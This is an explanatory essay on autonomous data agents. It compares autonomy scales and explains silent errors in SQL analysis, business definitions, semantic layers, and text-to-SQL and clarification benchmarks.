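# From copilots to autonomous data agents: what it would take for AI to do data work without human review

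## What data agents do and how their autonomy is graded

A data agent is software that works on an organisation's data using a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text and code. It may find records, clean them, query them, move them between systems or report what they show. People use the term both for chat windows that suggest a single database query and for products advertised as AI data scientists. These products differ mostly in how much a person still has to check, so an organisation that wants to hand work over needs a way to tell how much checking a given product requires.

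Suppose a company sells a monthly subscription and its managers ask what causes churn, the business term for customers leaving. The evidence is in databases, which hold tables of rows and columns. One table has a row for each customer, another has a row for each payment, and a third has a row for each complaint to the support desk. A database also has a schema, a description of its tables, columns and links. Billing and support usually run on separate databases, so the company copies everything into a data warehouse, a database that gathers an organisation's data for analysis. It does this with a data pipeline, a chain of programs that cleans raw data and transforms it into usable tables. Analysts query the warehouse in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases.

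An analyst answering the churn question starts by finding the right tables. A large data warehouse can hold thousands, and several may look like the customer list. The analyst then cleans the data, because some customers appear twice, some cancellation dates are blank, and some accounts belong to the company's own testers. Next, the analyst joins tables by matching rows that share a customer number, which puts each person's payments and complaints alongside the date they left. The analyst can then compute the monthly churn rate, which is the number of customers who left during the month divided by the number who were paying at its start. If 10,000 people were paying on 1 March and 300 of them had cancelled by the end of the month, the rate is 3%. Finally, the analyst compares that rate across price plans or complaint histories and writes a report.

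A small mistake in the join can make all of this wrong. Suppose 100 of the 300 leavers had each filed four complaints and the other 200 had each filed one. Joining leavers to complaints yields 600 rows for 300 people, so a query that counts rows instead of people gives a churn rate of 6%. The breakdown is also wrong, because frequent complainers make up two thirds of the rows but only one third of the leavers, and the report will probably attribute the churn to the support desk. The query is valid SQL, so the database returns no error message. A wrong result produced without an error message is called a silent error.

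Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, divide data work into management, preparation and analysis. Management means tuning a database's settings, speeding up slow queries and diagnosing faults. Preparation means finding, cleaning and combining data, and analysis covers queries, charts and reports. The churn question falls mostly under preparation and analysis. Formally, they treat a data agent as a function, A: (T, D, E, M) → O, that takes a task, raw data, an environment of databases and tools, and one or more language models, and returns an output. They also stress that mistakes in data work usually spread. A misread schema leads to a wrong query, then a misleading analysis, then a bad decision.

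### Agents and copilots

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a warehouse, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. The model writes a query, the harness sends it to the warehouse, and the resulting table or error message becomes part of the model's next input. On the churn question, an agent might first list the tables, then pull twenty rows from one called "subscriptions", find the cancellation column mostly blank, and look for a table of account closures instead. ReAcTable, one of the systems that Zhu and colleagues review, uses this cycle of thought, action and observation to answer questions about tables. It writes SQL or Python, executes it, and uses the intermediate table to choose its next step.

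The loop is good at repairing mistakes that produce an error message. If the agent misspells a column name, the warehouse returns an error and the agent fixes it in the next query. An incorrect churn rate of 6% triggers no error, so the agent carries the mistake forward unless it compares the number of rows (600) with the number of customers (300).

A copilot is an AI assistant that suggests queries, code or text, which a person checks and runs. It may use exactly the same language model as a data agent, but an analyst reads every result before the next step, and so has a chance each time to notice that 600 is too many. Vendors don't keep to this usage. *Build a data copilot*, a tutorial from the large data warehouse company Snowflake, shows how to build a web app that writes SQL and runs it against the warehouse itself. The tutorial says the same pattern works in a scheduled job, where there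 may be no one at the screen. By the definition above, this software is a data agent, although the title calls it a copilot.

Researchers haven't quite settled what counts as an agent either. In *Data Agents*, a panel proposal for the VLDB database conference, Li and Luo (2026) say a data agent should not only run in a loop but also learn from feedback and improve over time. That is a demanding test, since Zhu and colleagues find that even the most advanced systems in their survey lack "genuine self-evolution".

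### The L0 to L5 scale

Car makers had a similar problem with the term "self-driving", which covered everything from lane-keeping to cars without a driver. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) responded with J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels by what the human does and what the machine does. Zhu and colleagues borrow the six levels for data agents because users who misjudge a product either reject good output or rely on bad output, and because nobody knows whether the operator or the vendor is responsible when a system fails at something beyond its abilities.

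| Level | Picks the task | Plans the workflow | Executes it | Supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assistance | Person | Person | Person, using the agent's suggestions | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Person | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Person | Agent | Agent | Person |
| L4, high autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Nobody |
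| L5, full autonomy | Agent | Agent, inventing new methods | Agent | Nobody |

In the paper's notation, each level has one line for the human and one for the agent. π stands for planning a workflow (the paper calls this "orchestrating"), ε stands for executing it, and a subscript shows who does it. At L0 the human does both, as when an analyst does the churn study alone, and the agent's line holds only the empty set.

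At L1, the human executes the task with one extra input, the agent's response. Formally, the agent takes a question and a language model and returns that response. Its inputs include neither the data nor the environment, so an L1 agent never touches the warehouse. The churn analyst describes her tables in a chat window, gets a query back, runs it, and discovers the duplicate customers herself.

At L2, the agent's part of the formula includes the data and the environment. A human still writes the plan, P, and the agent executes it with access to the warehouse and the results of its own actions. In the churn case, the data team sets the steps in advance: profile the customer table, remove duplicates, join to complaints, and compute the rate. The agent does each step and fixes its own failed queries. The formula for L2 has no term for supervision, but Zhu and colleagues write that people remain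 responsible for managing the whole pipeline.

Churn is their own example for L3. Given only the goal "analyze customer churn", the agent should work out which tables it needs, how to prepare them and which comparisons to make, then carry out all of these steps. The agent is now responsible for both π and ε. The human's line now contains only the word "Supervise", for both the plan and the execution. *Data Agents*, a conference tutorial by some of the same researchers (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes these supervisors as people who review plans and outcomes.

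At L4, a "Discover" step comes before planning, and the human's role is to "Receive". While monitoring the subscription company's data warehouse, the agent detects that one-off purchases are rising as monthly subscriptions fall, and it starts looking for the cause without anyone asking about churn. At L5, the agent also invents new methods. Zhu and colleagues imagine new sampling theories or kinds of chart. For the subscription company, the agent might invent a statistical technique for separating the effect of a price rise from that of a bad app update. Zhu and colleagues write that human involvement at this stage would be unnecessary and perhaps harmful.

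Between L3 and L4, supervision ends and the agent begins to choose its own tasks. There is no obvious reason why these changes should go together. A company could request the same churn report every month, let an agent plan and run the analysis, and send the result to managers without anyone checking it. That agent would fit neither level, because L3 requires more supervision and L4 requires more initiative. Most organisations that wanted to stop reviewing would probably try this arrangement first, since it is much less alarming than software that chooses its own tasks.

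The names borrowed from the driving standard can also mislead. In that standard, conditional automation (Level 3) lets the driver stop watching the road under stated conditions, as long as they can take over when the car alerts them. An L3 data agent needs constant supervision, which makes it closer to Level 2 for cars, where the car steers and brakes while the driver monitors it. Anyone who assumes that Level 3 means the same for data agents as for cars will expect too much.

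### Where current systems stand

Zhu and colleagues place many recent systems at L2, nearly always because a person designed the workflow. CleanAgent standardises messy columns using four components that its developers specified. Chase-SQL turns questions into SQL, and its developers trained a language model solely to choose among candidate queries, so the design doesn't carry over to jobs such as merging two customer lists.

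Alpha-SQL is harder to grade. For each question it assembles its own sequence of actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and spends more effort on the promising ones. Zhu and colleagues still keep it at L2, because they regard the search as a heuristic rather than deliberate planning, and because its developers designed the available actions by hand for SQL alone. The second reason is better than the first, which is debatable because it's not clear why using a search should count against a sequence that suits the question.

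Zhu and colleagues coin the term Proto-L3 for systems that plan some workflows themselves but do not yet do so reliably across data work. They list eleven, including Google's BigQuery and Snowflake's Cortex. Data Interpreter, an academic system, breaks a goal into a graph of tasks, turns that into a graph of executable actions, and revises the graph when an action fails. iDataLake and AOP assemble pipelines from predefined operations. JoyAgent can build new tools by recombining simpler ones. AgenticData also writes code for operations outside its predefined set, although Zhu and colleagues find no validation that this code is effective and robust.

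None of the eleven counts as a full L3, for reasons that differ a good deal in kind:

- Most of them plan only with operations that someone defined for them.
- They cover part of data work, chiefly analysis, and leave out jobs such as tuning or diagnosing the database.
- They repair the last failed step without reconsidering the overall approach, so they can circle around a symptom and never reach its cause.
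- Their developers built and tested them on data that stands still, whereas real schemas and real data change.

Zhu and colleagues require a true L3 agent to be a versatile expert across the whole of data work, so an agent that planned and ran every churn analysis perfectly but never touched a database setting would remain a Proto-L3. Their verdict that no system has reached L3 therefore doesn't mean that no system can take a churn question and plan the work alone. The habit of repairing steps without rethinking the approach is more worrying for the subscription company than the gap in coverage, because an agent could fix six failed queries in a row and still be working from the wrong customer table.

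They add that in a Proto-L3 system, accountability stays with the people who designed it, and the agent can't reliably justify its errors or take responsibility for them. Whether software could ever do so is partly a legal matter, and better engineering won't settle it.

An L4 agent would also have to find problems worth investigating, manage its own resources, accuracy and security well enough to need no oversight, and make long-range trade-offs, such as paying for data cleaning now to get better analysis next year. Luo and colleagues call fully realised L4 and L5 agents "speculative", and they think the pressing near-term work is to make L2 and Proto-L3 agents more robust, transparent and governable.

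The survey first appeared in October 2025. Later revisions added newer systems and tests but did not change its verdict. The tutorial, from February 2026, repeats that verdict and lists thirteen Proto-L3 systems, all from 2024 or 2025. The verdict therefore describes systems built on the language models of those years. A stronger model would help with some of the gaps, especially the failure to rethink an approach. But a system whose designers fixed the workflow in advance would stay at L2 even with a stronger model, because a fixed workflow is L2 by definition.

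Products have since moved toward L3. In March 2026 Snowflake showed a research preview of Project SnowWork, which is meant to plan and carry out multistep workflows for business users. Techzine reported that it should produce churn analyses, forecasts, supply chain reports and presentation slides. This description is almost identical to the L3 example. But in SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake previews project to automate workflows with AI agents* (2026), Bala Kasiviswanathan, the Snowflake vice president responsible for AI experiences, cautioned that the platform works best with existing processes. An agent that does well mainly where people have already worked out the process is still partly L2.

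### Grading by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses a quite different scale. It covers AI agents in general and describes products as they stood in June 2025. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement. Under this definition, developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and can set the same agent, with the same model and tools, to work at any of five levels, each named after the user's role.

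A user acting as operator stays in charge throughout and calls on the agent for help. Copilots work this way. The churn analyst plans the study, and the agent offers a query when she wants one. A user acting as collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. The analyst might give the agent the data cleaning, keep the interpretation for herself, and take over whenever the agent makes a mistake. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and executes the work and asks for advice when it needs it. For example, it might ask whether a customer who pauses a subscription has left. The analyst can answer and request changes, but she may have no way to take over the work directly.

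The agent contacts an approver only when it encounters a problem it can't resolve or needs approval for a consequential action, such as overwriting a table. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay cautions against agents that let the user only observe, because small errors compound over many steps with nobody to stop them, and the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It allows for exceptions, such as a sealed test environment or material so complex that human intervention would only make the result worse.

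It is useful to separate autonomy from capability. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The subscription company might let a crude, script-like agent count cancellations every night without review, but closely supervise a far more capable one while it works out why people cancel. Zhu and colleagues' scale can't represent that arrangement, because an agent moves up it mainly by being able to do more. Their levels combine abilities, such as planning, with who is responsible for checking the work, even though a company's decision to keep checking doesn't make its agent less capable.

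Capability still limits how much autonomy a developer can usefully give an agent. A developer gains little by making the user a consultant to an agent that can't plan, and the essay accepts that capability influences autonomy. The essay's proposed measure of autonomy, which it calls an assisted evaluation, also mixes the two. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on the tasks without help. If the agent falls short, the tester allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that stops because its developers built it to ask permission can therefore get the same grade as one that stops because it is stuck. A company deciding whether to withdraw its reviewer needs to distinguish between them, because it could safely give the first agent more autonomy, while the second would fail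 without the reviewer.

### How vendors draw the line

Companies that sell data software have their own scales. *More than an AI copilot* (Perry, 2026), an article written for Snowflake, sets out five stages that end in autonomous data engineering (data engineering is the building and upkeep of pipelines). Perry argues that AI tools have become very good at operational work such as generating code and debugging failures, but that they also multiply the demand for data and therefore the amount people have to manage. A summary of the article describes the progression as a shift from managing pipelines by hand to concentrating on data products that serve business outcomes.

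Snowflake's stages describe how a data team spends its day. A buyer may reasonably care about that, but the stages don't specify who reviews a pipeline change before it takes effect, which is what separates L3 from L4. They also cover only data engineering, while Zhu and colleagues want one scale for all data work, so a "stage three" has no fixed relation to an "L3". Matillion, which sells pipeline software, counts only three stages. They begin with a "Co-Pilot Era", in which the company launched a product that turns plain English into working code, and lead to data engineering that agents run autonomously.

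A vendor has an interest in an autonomy scale that puts its next product at the top level. On 1 November, Reis (2026) wrote in *The Great Data Interregnum*, a newsletter on the data industry, that almost every data vendor now claims to have built its product for agents all along, but that he wasn't so sure.

The mixed messages can come from one company. MotherDuck, the data company that Tigani runs, promoted his article on what data teams should do next, *The dawn of the Data Intelligence Engineer* (Tigani, 2026), with the claim that agents can run the traditional work. Less than three weeks later, the same blog featured Joseph Machado, a former Netflix data engineer, in *Why One-Shotting Doesn't Work for Real Data Engineering ft. Joseph Machado* (MotherDuck, 2026). One-shotting means expecting finished work from a single prompt, and according to the article's introduction, Machado still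 reads every line of code that an AI generates. Agents may well be able to do the work while an experienced engineer sees good reason to check it, but the claim and the practice will look contradictory on a scale that doesn't separate whether agents can do the work from whether someone should check it.

### Whether one number is enough

An agent studying customer churn reads tables in the data warehouse and may build temporary tables of its own. It might also delete duplicate customers from a table that billing and a dozen other reports may depend on. A mistake in reading spoils the churn report, but a mistake in deleting spoils everything that later draws on that table, including work by people who have never heard of the churn study. Letting the agent read without review could therefore be acceptable even where letting it delete without review would be reckless, though its ability to plan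 is the same in both cases.

A single autonomy level doesn't show how much an agent is able to do. Luo and colleagues hint at this when they write that responsibility and guarantees become harder to settle as autonomy grows, especially once agents can modify data, configurations or pipelines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* handles the problem better because it separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent that has dozens of tools but asks before using any of them has low autonomy and high agency. Permission to write to a database increases an agent's agency but may not change its autonomy level.

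The essay proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate holds only for a particular set of tools and environment. In one of the essay's examples, adding a tool that can manipulate a database can void the certificate, because the agent then meets new situations in which it may need approval. If the churn agent earned its grade with read-only access, that grade would lapse once someone let it delete duplicates.

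The driving standard also addresses this, in a part that Zhu and colleagues did not adopt. A J3016 level applies to a particular feature under stated conditions, called its operational design domain, so the same car can have a Level 4 parking feature and a Level 2 motorway feature. The data-agent scale has levels but no such domain, although Luo and colleagues list "defining safe operating regions" among the open problems.

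A single number is useful for quick comparisons, since a buyer with twenty products to compare won't read twenty profiles. Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to give the field a common vocabulary, which it lacked, and their levels work well as a quick way to show whether a person or the software plans the work. Grading every system on its riskiest action would keep the single number but hide some of the system's autonomy. An agent that reads freely and asks before every write would get the grade of its writes, even though its unsupervised reading is what saves the company time.

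A usable description of the churn agent specifies what it can do alone and what analysts must check. The agent reads any table in the sales and support schemas and plans its own queries without review. It writes freely to a scratch area that no other report uses. Analysts approve every change to a shared table and read the report before the managers do. The company could relax any one of these terms without changing the others.

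An agent that can only read data when working without review won't damage the tables, but it can still report the wrong churn rate, for example by counting free trials as customers when the finance department doesn't. People disagree about such definitions too. As Reis puts it, "The business still can't agree on what constitutes a customer."

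## Knowing what the data mean

When departments disagree about what counts as a customer, a data agent has to pick a definition, and it can pick the wrong one without causing an error. Suppose a manager at the subscription company asks how many active customers it had in March. Finance counts everyone whose paid subscription was still running on 31 March. Ignoring new sign-ups, 300 of the 10,000 people paying on 1 March cancelled, so finance's answer is 9,700. The product team counts everyone who opened the app in March. Its answer is 9,000, made up of 7,600 of the people who stayed, 200 of the 300 who left, and 1,200 people on free trials.

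Both definitions are reasonable. Finance wants to know whom it can bill in April, and the product team wants to know who uses the app. But only 7,600 people appear in both counts, and a free-trial promotion would raise the product team's count without changing finance's. Either query takes a few lines of valid SQL. An agent that runs the wrong one makes a silent error that better SQL skills wouldn't prevent.

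Choosing the wrong table does the same damage. In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) quote a colleague who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." Columns can be just as unclear. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026) point out that a column of whole numbers may hold a count or a yes/no flag. A written description has to settle which. If a "complaints" column holds 1 for anybody who has ever complained, adding it up gives the number of people who complained, not the number of complaints. Varadharajan and colleagues found that only 5% of the 7,860 tables in Spider 2.0-Snow, a widely used test of database question answering, had a description.

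### Where an agent can look

An agent usually starts with whatever table descriptions people have written. Search software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and returns the descriptions whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This narrows thousands of tables to a few candidates, but it works badly on near-duplicate tables because their descriptions are nearly identical too.

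Descriptions become outdated when someone changes a table without updating them. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* They renamed every table and column in 30 databases with meaningless codes but kept the old descriptions, so that 213 of 2,312 descriptions cited names that no longer existed. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 69.1% of its tasks, down from 80.0% on the original databases. Correcting the descriptions raised this to 79.0%. A query that uses an outdated column name fails, which at least reveals the problem, but a query that uses last year's definition of an active customer still runs and returns a number based on the wrong definition.

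Sampling a few dozen rows shows what a column holds, such as whether a cancelled account has the status "cancelled" or "C". A sample is current when the agent takes it, but a stored sample goes out of date as soon as a new status code appears. Sampling also can't show whether an analysis should count free trials.

Past queries show which tables analysts join and which rows they leave out. They can also be out of date, so a filter that excluded every test account in 2024 may miss newer ones. The data pipeline's code is better evidence because it produces the table. At OpenAI, the coding agent Codex reads this code to work out, for example, whether a table covers only ChatGPT's own traffic. Xu and colleagues conclude that "Meaning lives in code". Summaries of the code still need updating whenever it changes, and even current code shows only what the pipeline does, which may not be what the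 finance team wanted.

Some facts about data exist only in messages and documents. When someone asked OpenAI's agent why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December, it traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025 and caused an undercount. Even a perfectly written query on the undercounted data would have made the dip look like a real fall in usage.

An agent can also remember corrections. OpenAI's agent answered a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator in 1 minute 22 seconds with its memory, but was still working after 22 minutes without it. The memory stores details that are hard to infer from other sources, such as the exact text that identifies one experiment. But a correction can become outdated when the definition it was based on changes, and a wrong one saved for the whole company will mislead people who never saw the original conversation.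 OpenAI lets users edit memories and choose whether they are personal or global.

These sources may not record how the company defines "active customer," but a semantic layer does. It is a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms to exact calculations. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, say that a good one specifies which table to use for which kind of question, the formula for each measure, how tables join, quirks in the data, and how to read ambiguous phrases, such as whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the newest data. The layer becomes outdated when the business changes and nobody updates it. If the subscription company launches an annual plan, for example, someone has to decide when an annual member who has stopped using the app counts as lost.

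Giving an agent all of this at once doesn't work well either. Emma Tang runs data platform engineering at OpenAI, and her team's tests showed that less context can produce better answers. She told VentureBeat that the model also tends to be overconfident about having found the right table. Her team got better results by telling it to spend longer comparing candidates.

### Two companies' agents

In January 2026, OpenAI's agent ran on GPT-5.2 and worked on a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. (ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* later put the number of tables at 90,000.) Xu and colleagues describe six layers of context: table usage (including schemas and past queries), expert descriptions, what Codex learns from the code, company documents, memory, and live warehouse queries. A daily job merges the first three into one description of each table,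 and the agent retrieves only the parts relevant to a question.

The agent has the same permissions as the person using it, so it can't show employees tables they couldn't already open. If they lack access, the agent either tells them or uses other data they are allowed to see. Substituting data is risky because the new table may well be one of the near-duplicates that differ in some important way.

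OpenAI's staff test the agent with questions they write about important metrics, each paired with a "golden" SQL query that gives the expected result. A grader compares the agent's SQL and result with the golden versions, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. These tests run continuously, so a change that makes the agent worse should show up quickly. OpenAI's post gives no scores. The company still expects people to check the agent's answers, and the agent lists its assumptions and links to the raw results so that they can.

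Another company has been more open about failure. InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (roughly, "From AI data retrieval to intelligent analysis", 2026) is a conference talk by an engineer at a company it doesn't name. The Chinese business site Huxiu republished it in July. The team started in 2024, encouraged by public scores of 85% to 91% on a test called Spider, and built its first version in less than a week. The software indexed about a million tables, searched them by embedding, and had a language model write the SQL in one step.

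The team then tried it on its own simplified test of just over fifty questions. Fewer than 40% of the queries gave the right result, and only 50–60% were valid SQL. Table search scored about 56% on mean reciprocal rank, which awards 1 if the right table comes first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. The team blamed much of this on tables that differed only slightly and on missing business rules, which led to queries that ran but gave wrong conclusions.

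Five redesigns followed:

1. Specialised agents replaced the single step. One identifies the business area, which cuts a million tables to a few hundred. Another picks candidate tables, and a third writes the SQL. Users confirm the area and then the tables before the software loads full schemas. The SQL agent asks which definition to use if several fit, writes three candidate queries, chooses one and checks it with a compiler.
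2. User profiles and memory made answers depend on who was asking. An operations employee in Singapore who asks about falling sales now gets Singapore's tables and a filter for that region, while someone in global finance gets company-wide figures.
3. A semantic model took over many calculations. The language model writes a short request that names a measure, a period and a region, and conventional software translates it into SQL. Simple exploratory questions still go straight to SQL.
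4. A layered file system and an isolated place to run code let the agent load context as needed, so that long analyses don't overload the model.
5. "Skills" let users define their own multistep analyses for the agent to follow.

The redesigns that deal most directly with meaning rely on people. In the first, a user must approve the agent's choice of tables. For the semantic model, another agent drafts definitions from existing queries and dashboards, and a data expert reviews every draft before it goes live. Experts then keep correcting the model based on user feedback. This moves some of the human review from the answers to the definitions, which is probably more efficient because one approved definition can serve thousands of questions.

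### From Spider to Spider 2.0

The test that had encouraged the team was a poor guide to a warehouse with a million tables. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a database query. An early benchmark, WikiSQL, used single tables and limited SQL, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). Spider followed in 2018 with 10,181 questions on 200 databases, and tested systems on schemas they had not seen. BIRD added larger and messier databases. As *GROUND* (2026) notes, neither Spider nor BIRD made approved metrics, required filters or rules about who may see which rows a main part of the test.

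Rumiantsau and Fokeev recount that GPT-4's accuracy on the BIRD benchmark rose from 34.88% to 54.89% when each question came with a sentence of background knowledge. Human experts improved by about the same amount, from 72.37% to 92.96%. So even skilled analysts get many questions wrong when they aren't told what the data mean.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 632 problems from real business databases, some with more than 1,000 columns. The answers can run to over 100 lines of SQL. An agent using o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 21.3% of the problems, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider and 73.0% on the BIRD benchmark.

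Those results are now out of date. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site has a public leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions on databases hosted by Snowflake. A basic agent scores 12.98% there with GPT-4o and 23.58% with o1-preview. By February 2026 QUVI, an agent built around a semantic layer and running on Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 94.15%. In May 2026 the top score was 96.70%, according to Varadharajan and colleagues. All of these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

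The top-scoring systems owe a lot of their performance to the software around the model. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, an undated ranking of models on a related test, gives Claude Sonnet 5 only 50.6%. Interfaze is a vendor and ranks its own model first, at 52.9%, so the exact order isn't very reliable, but scores near 50% are far below those of the best complete systems.

A system that scores 96.70% also may not do as well on another company's data. XLANG Lab released all the questions and their expected results in December 2024, so developers have had a long time to tune their systems to them. Varadharajan and colleagues took systems that score 63–73% on Spider 2.0-Snow and tested them on 900 questions about the production database of DevRev, whose software tracks support tickets and other work. Those systems scored 27–37%. The researchers' own system scored 91.7%, but several of them work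 at DevRev, and they designed both the test and the system around columns that contain whole lists of records. Part of the other systems' drop is therefore due to unfamiliar SQL rather than to unfamiliarity with what the data mean. A buyer would still be unwise to expect an agent to match its leaderboard score when it is first used on a new warehouse.

### What a semantic layer adds

Companies that sell semantic layers or similar tools have run most of the comparisons. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for one of them, Cube. In April 2026 they gave three models 100 questions about a retail dataset, once with only the schema and once with a four-kilobyte document of definitions and conventions added. They also collect earlier results, some of which appear here with their own:

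| Who ran the test | Model or product | Without definitions | With definitions | Sells such tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% | Yes |
| dbt Labs, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 100.0% | Yes |
| dbt Labs, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% | Yes |
| Databricks, 2025 | AI/BI Genie (15 questions) | 53% | 100% | Yes |
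| Bayer, 2024 | GPT-4 (60 questions) | 8.3% | 78.3% | No |

Results improved in every test, including one that Bayer, a drug company, ran on its own safety data. The size of the gains is less certain, because Cube gave each model one attempt and no tools. An agent could have sampled values and recovered some of the missing information itself. Even with the document, the models got almost a third of the questions wrong.

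For unreviewed work, how an agent fails may matter more than how often it fails. dbt Labs found that its semantic layer mostly failed by refusing to answer, while models writing SQL directly failed by returning wrong numbers as if they were correct. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that refusal is built into a semantic layer that generates the SQL itself, because the layer returns an error when asked for something it doesn't define.

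Khoeurn and colleagues found an exception in QUVI, whose semantic layer includes a translator that turns a structured request into SQL. In one task, the agent requested data on hurricanes in certain states. The translator had no way to join the two tables, so it dropped the filter on states and returned SQL anyway.

They also tested whether the translator was worth having, in November 2026. Every version of the agent could read the layer's business terms. The full version (A) had the translator, which was also its only way to discover the real names of tables and columns. A second version (S) replaced the translator with a simple lookup of the table and formula behind each term. A third (C) had neither and had to guess. If SR is the share of tasks solved, the apparent value of the translator splits into two parts:

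SR(A) − SR(C) = [SR(A) − SR(S)] + [SR(S) − SR(C)]

The first bracket is the effect of translating, and the second is the effect of seeing the real names. On 197 tasks in Google's BigQuery with Gemini 3.1 Pro, A solved 64.8%, S solved 83.1% and C solved 58.2%. Seeing the names therefore added 24.9 points and translating took away 18.3, which made the translator appear to add 6.6. The lookup also beat the translator in all seven other settings, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The translator could join only directly linked tables, and 67 of its 436 BigQuery metrics failed to compile, so the agent used up turns on the translator and then usually wrote the SQL itself.

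Two of the researchers work for QUVI's vendor, which makes a result unfavorable to the product easier to believe. The result suggests that an agent should be able to read the definitions directly instead of only through a translator. Still, a model that writes its own SQL can leave out a filter that finance requires, so for official figures such as monthly churn, a company may reasonably prefer a translator that covers a few approved metrics completely.

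### When to ask

An agent can't tell from the tables whether a manager wanted finance's count or the product team's. It has to ask, and tests suggest that models have been worse at asking than at writing SQL.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took database tasks with clear answers and made them ambiguous by using vague terms such as "elderly people" or deleting a definition that the task depended on. The model could ask a simulated user a limited number of questions, and after solving the first part it had to handle a follow-up request. In October 2025, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the 600 tasks in a fixed conversation format, and 17.00% when it could choose its own actions. Its results improved significantly when the researchers gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, which indicates that it could write the queries but had failed to find out what they should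 contain.

A language model simulating the user tends to give away the answer, and ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. Huo and colleagues reduced this to as little as 2.7% by making the simulator classify each question before replying. Across seven models, success rates with the improved simulator correlated fairly strongly with success rates with real people (0.84).

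Newer models ask better questions but still stop too early. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from the smaller version of BIRD-Interact. They kept only tasks that the model could solve once it had every clarification, so the scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's. It got 22.8% of the tasks right without asking questions and 74.3% when it asked them. On average, it found 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in a task. In more than half of its correct answers, it hadn't asked about at least one ambiguity and happened to make the right assumption.

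Forcing the model to ask more questions raised its accuracy from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, but nearly half of the ten were about minor points or things the user couldn't answer. Telling it to plan its questions first worked less well than one might expect, because it planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3. It seemed to become confident enough to proceed after a few replies. Giving it the whole database at the start made it ask even fewer questions, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%.

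Li and colleagues address this by keeping the planned questions in a list outside the model and blocking the final query until the model has asked or deliberately dropped each one. The share of tasks where the model answered wrongly after failing to ask about an ambiguity fell from 17.0% to 8.2%, with roughly two extra questions per task. On a larger set of 225 tasks, the model also resolved more of the ambiguities, and this share fell from 19.1% to 8.4%, but overall accuracy stayed at 67.1%.

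If an agent asked about everything, people would soon stop reading its questions. OpenAI's agent asks when a request is unclear, but if nobody replies it picks a sensible default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth. A default is fine for a date range printed at the top of the answer, but riskier for "active customer", where the choice of definition changes the count by 700. The agent could run both queries and ask only if the results differ enough to matter, which takes little extra work when it already has the competing definitions.

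An agent that runs a report overnight has nobody to ask, so the subscription company would have to settle the definition beforehand and record it in the semantic layer. If the agent finds a case the definition doesn't cover, such as a customer who has paused a subscription, it should report both figures or hold the report until someone decides.

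## Planning and carrying out an analysis

Once a company has settled what "active customer" means, an agent still has to decide what to calculate, find the values, match records that describe the same customer, do the arithmetic, and return the result in the form the manager wanted. A mistake at any of these steps can be a silent error. On two demanding tests from 2026, the best agents got at least a third of the questions wrong.

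Text-to-SQL benchmarks test only part of this work, because each question usually concerns one database and a correct query is enough to pass. Their scores may also be too high. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts Spider 2.0-Snow's rate of annotation errors, such as wrong reference answers, at 62.8%. A system that scores 96.70% on that benchmark has probably reproduced some of the errors.

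Ma and colleagues wanted a test closer to what companies need, so they interviewed six enterprises that were developing data agents and analysed the responses, which took about two months. The enterprises were in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, subscription software and healthcare. One, which makes project-management software, kept its customers and support tickets in two PostgreSQL databases, its invoices in MongoDB (which stores documents instead of tables) and its sales records in Salesforce. Matching customers across these systems meant recognising that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same company. Listing the deals "at risk" meant applying the company's own rule, which covered deals due within 30 days with less than a 50% chance of closing, and accounts with billing problems or falling usage.

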